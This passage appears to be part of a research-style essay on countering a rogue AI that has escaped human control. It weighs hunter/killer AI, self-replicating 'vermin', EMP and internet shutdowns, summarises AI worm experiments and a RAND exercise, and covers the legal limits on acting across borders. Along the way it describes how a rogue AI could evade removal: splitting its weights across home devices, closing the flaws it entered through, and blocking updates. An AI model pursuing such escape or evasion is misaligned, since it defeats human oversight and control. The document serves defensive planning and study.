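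The rogue AI could also fight back. Vermeer doubts that vermin could adapt fast enough to survive against a sufficiently intelligent opponent. He treats the kill switch as optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover it and use it to wipe out the vermin. If the vermin accepted only signed orders, as Hajime did, that risk would be lower unless the rogue AI stole the key. Vermeer's other reason is that recovery might be a secondary concern in such a crisis. That may be true if human survival is at stake, but people would have to be very sure that it was before releasing a program they could not recall. Geist's original concept shows how the plan could go wrong, since it described digital organisms that escaped from a simulation into real computers.

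### Hunter/killer AI

Vermeer's second proposal is a "hunter/killer AI", which would follow the rogue AI from system to system and erase it. It would need:

- the same hacking skill as the vermin
- the ability to disrupt, contain or eradicate an opponent that adapts and has substantial computing power
- to remain under human control or share human aims.

The first requirement already looks achievable. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released an AI worm from one machine into an isolated network of varied computers. The worm ran on a language model small enough for a single graphics processor. It found flaws, gained administrator access and installed working copies of itself. Break-ins often failed, but the surviving copies kept retrying difficult targets until an attack succeeded. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an open model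 with 27 billion parameters spread across four virtual machines on three continents, using a different flaw each time.

The other two requirements may be incompatible. Vermeer argues that a hunter might need the rogue AI's independence to defeat it, but that this independence might also let the hunter escape human control. A second AI could supervise the hunter, but its restrictions might make the hunter too weak to win. Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, goes further in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), arguing that the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as the rogue AI.

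Nobody has tested how much independence a hunter would need. Deleting a known program from a computer takes little judgement once the hunter has administrator access, as the removal of PlugX shows. Getting that access takes much more judgement, particularly if the rogue AI is defending the machine. The dilemma is therefore likely to be mild if the agent hides badly and severe if it defends every machine it runs on.

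Vermeer sees greater computing power as one possible advantage for the hunter. The rogue AI would have to gather computing power from stolen machines, while governments and companies could give the hunter whole data centres. If computing power largely determines capability, this might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control.

The data centres could help with control as well. The hunter's model could stay on its owners' machines and send out only small programs that search for the rogue AI and delete it. The owners could stop the hunter by switching off those machines, if the small programs were designed to shut down when they lost contact. This would make the hunter more like the police operations than like Welchia. But it would depend on a working network, and the rogue AI could try to cut the connection or attack the data centres directly. The advantage would also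 disappear if the rogue AI had taken over large data centres of its own.

### A late start and a locked door

A hunter would usually start after its target. *Ethics in rotten apples* (2023) models this with a malicious "black worm" and a benign "white worm" that spread at the same rate. When the white worm reaches a computer, it stays dormant at first to give the owner a chance to install the fix. It then uses the computer to spread further and forces the update. Waiting longer is more respectful of the owner but gives the black worm more time to spread.

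A white worm that starts late can be far outnumbered. Suppose the white worm and the black worm both double in number every six hours, and the white worm starts two days later. By then the black worm has doubled eight times, so it has 256 times as many copies, and it keeps that ratio until it begins to run out of new machines.

The white worm can still catch up in the model because it can enter computers that the black worm has already infected. A rogue agent could prevent this by closing the flaw it entered through, as Hajime did when it blocked the ports it had used. The hunter would then need a second way into each type of machine. Vermeer notes a similar problem in a footnote, saying that his proposal assumes the rogue AI has not "somehow inoculated" its computers against the vermin.

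Copies that are not running would be even harder to find. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI that splits its weights among many home devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news and reassembles the AI when reports suggest the emergency is over. A hunter that looked for unusual activity would miss the hidden pieces. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns more generally that finding the hardware a rogue AI runs on could be very difficult or effectively impossible. It expresses optimism only about cases where the AI has spread to a few easily located data centres.

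### Compared with a pulse or an internet shutdown

Vermeer compares tool AI with two much blunter options. One is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates damaging voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The other is to shut down the internet by disrupting the systems that direct its traffic or by physically disconnecting it.

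| Option | What the United States would need | How the rogue AI might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | About 50 to 100 detonations to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States strongly, and no nuclear retaliation | Buildings and surge protection shield its hardware, or it recovers from backups |
| Stopping traffic between networks | Control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably abroad | It finds routes through smaller or private networks |
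| Shutting down the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States | It uses numerical addresses directly or relies on stored records |
| Disconnecting exchanges and undersea cables | Thousands of people acting at hundreds of sites around the world | It uses satellites, private links and connections within countries |
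| Tool AI | A program that can beat the rogue AI and, in the hunter's case, stay under control | It adapts faster than the program or removes it |

An electromagnetic pulse could do more harm to people than to the AI. It might wreck the power grid while leaving computers inside solid buildings working, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for the start of a war. Vermeer estimates that covering even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

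An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it and coordinate that work without the internet. A complete shutdown is probably impossible, although Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. Shutting down the domain name system would work slowly, because most lookups would keep succeeding for about a day.

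Vermeer concludes that tool AI is relatively more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it "highly speculative". He said in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, published in January 2026, "We have only bad options left to us." The ranking also depends on different kinds of evidence, because engineers know a good deal about why a pulse or a shutdown might fail, but nobody has built and tested a hunter/killer AI. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he broadly agreed with the paper but was even more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check.

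### Before or after containment

Vermeer suggests combining the options. In his example, governments would release tool AI first, then restrict the internet to stop the rogue AI from spreading and coordinating, and keep the pulse as a last resort.

Gruetzemacher would use the hunter later in the response, which his framework divides into containment and threat neutralisation. Containment deprives the AI of the computers, networks and power it needs, and threat neutralisation removes whatever is left of it before people restore them. He argues that a hunter would be more useful for neutralisation because it cannot cut off an AI's resources as quickly as a shutdown can. His framework is unclear about how drastic a step releasing one would be. He lists "countermeasure AI" among the mildest responses, but in a footnote he places Vermeer's tools in the next class, alongside shutting down networks.

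A hunter sent before a network shutdown has to keep up with an AI that is still spreading. After a shutdown, the AI can no longer multiply freely, but the hunter cannot travel across the disconnected network either. Technicians would have to reconnect machines in small groups or install the hunter by hand. It would then be less like a worm and more like an ordinary removal tool, which owners could test before running on their own machines.

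Gruetzemacher's order therefore seems safer where containment is possible. The hunter would have much less to do, so developers could keep it narrow. But people would have to live without parts of the internet, or even without power, while the search continued.

Neither drawback would be severe just after an escape, while the AI still depended on a few identifiable computers. Gruetzemacher calls this period the "self-exfiltration window".

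### Who did it, and who may respond

Before releasing a hunter, a government would have to know that it was dealing with a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested how officials might handle this. Across four runs, 50 participants, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior national security advisers. They first learned of a huge cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they found out that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

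If China had launched the attack, the participants considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they instead wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, and they could not easily do both. A hunter would make blaming the wrong attacker more dangerous, because a US program breaking into Chinese computers could look like an attack, especially if China did not yet know about the rogue AI.

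All four groups wanted to be able to counterattack the rogue AI but were unsure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Participants also asked for rules of engagement for this new type of opponent, a communication channel with China set up in advance, and ways to work quickly with AI companies, which employ most of the experts. One group pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and computer networks that everyone would use to coordinate.

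The exercise cannot show whether any of these measures would work, since the participants only discussed them in two-hour sessions. It does suggest that a government with a working hunter/killer AI could still lose days deciding whether to release it. The participants thought some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating compromised data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

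### Crossing borders

The anonymous programmers who wrote Welchia and Hajime had no legal right to enter other people's computers, even if they meant well, and a company hunting its own escaped model would face the same obstacle.

Police can get permission from a court, but usually only for computers in their own country. Since December 2016, US rules have allowed a single judge to approve remote searches of hacked computers across many parts of the United States, but not in other countries. The FBI therefore cleaned PlugX only from computers in the United States, and Sekoia left other governments to decide whether to clean computers in their own countries. In the Emotet operation, the police file reached American computers from servers abroad, but the Justice Department was careful to say that foreign officers had placed it there.

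Waiting for each country to agree was workable for PlugX because the malware did not move to avoid removal. A rogue AI could move to whichever country was slowest to decide. A hunter could respect borders by skipping certain internet addresses, as Hajime skipped those of the US Department of Defense, but the AI could then survive on the skipped computers and return from them.

A government might act without permission. States disagree about whether entering a foreign computer remotely always violates the other country's sovereignty. France has taken a broad view of what counts as a violation, while the United Kingdom has denied that any separate rule forbids it. International law recognises a plea of necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm another state's essential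 interests. A government might meet that test with a hunter that deleted only the rogue AI, but probably not with digital vermin that slowed another country's hospitals.

Gruetzemacher writes that responding to a widely spread AI would require governments either to coordinate or to violate other nations' sovereignty. Coordination would be much easier before a crisis, when governments could agree on who may authorise a hunter, what evidence they need and how to stop it. They could also test it together, which might prevent another Welchia.

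Many computer owners already allow software companies to send them updates, and a company can lawfully distribute a removal tool the same way. Microsoft did this against Blaster in January 2004 and reported that its tool had helped clean 8 million computers that month, without breaking into any of them. Yet researchers monitoring Blaster saw little change in its remaining activity, apparently because many owners did not know or care that their computers were infected. A rogue agent could also survive by blocking updates on every machine it controlled.
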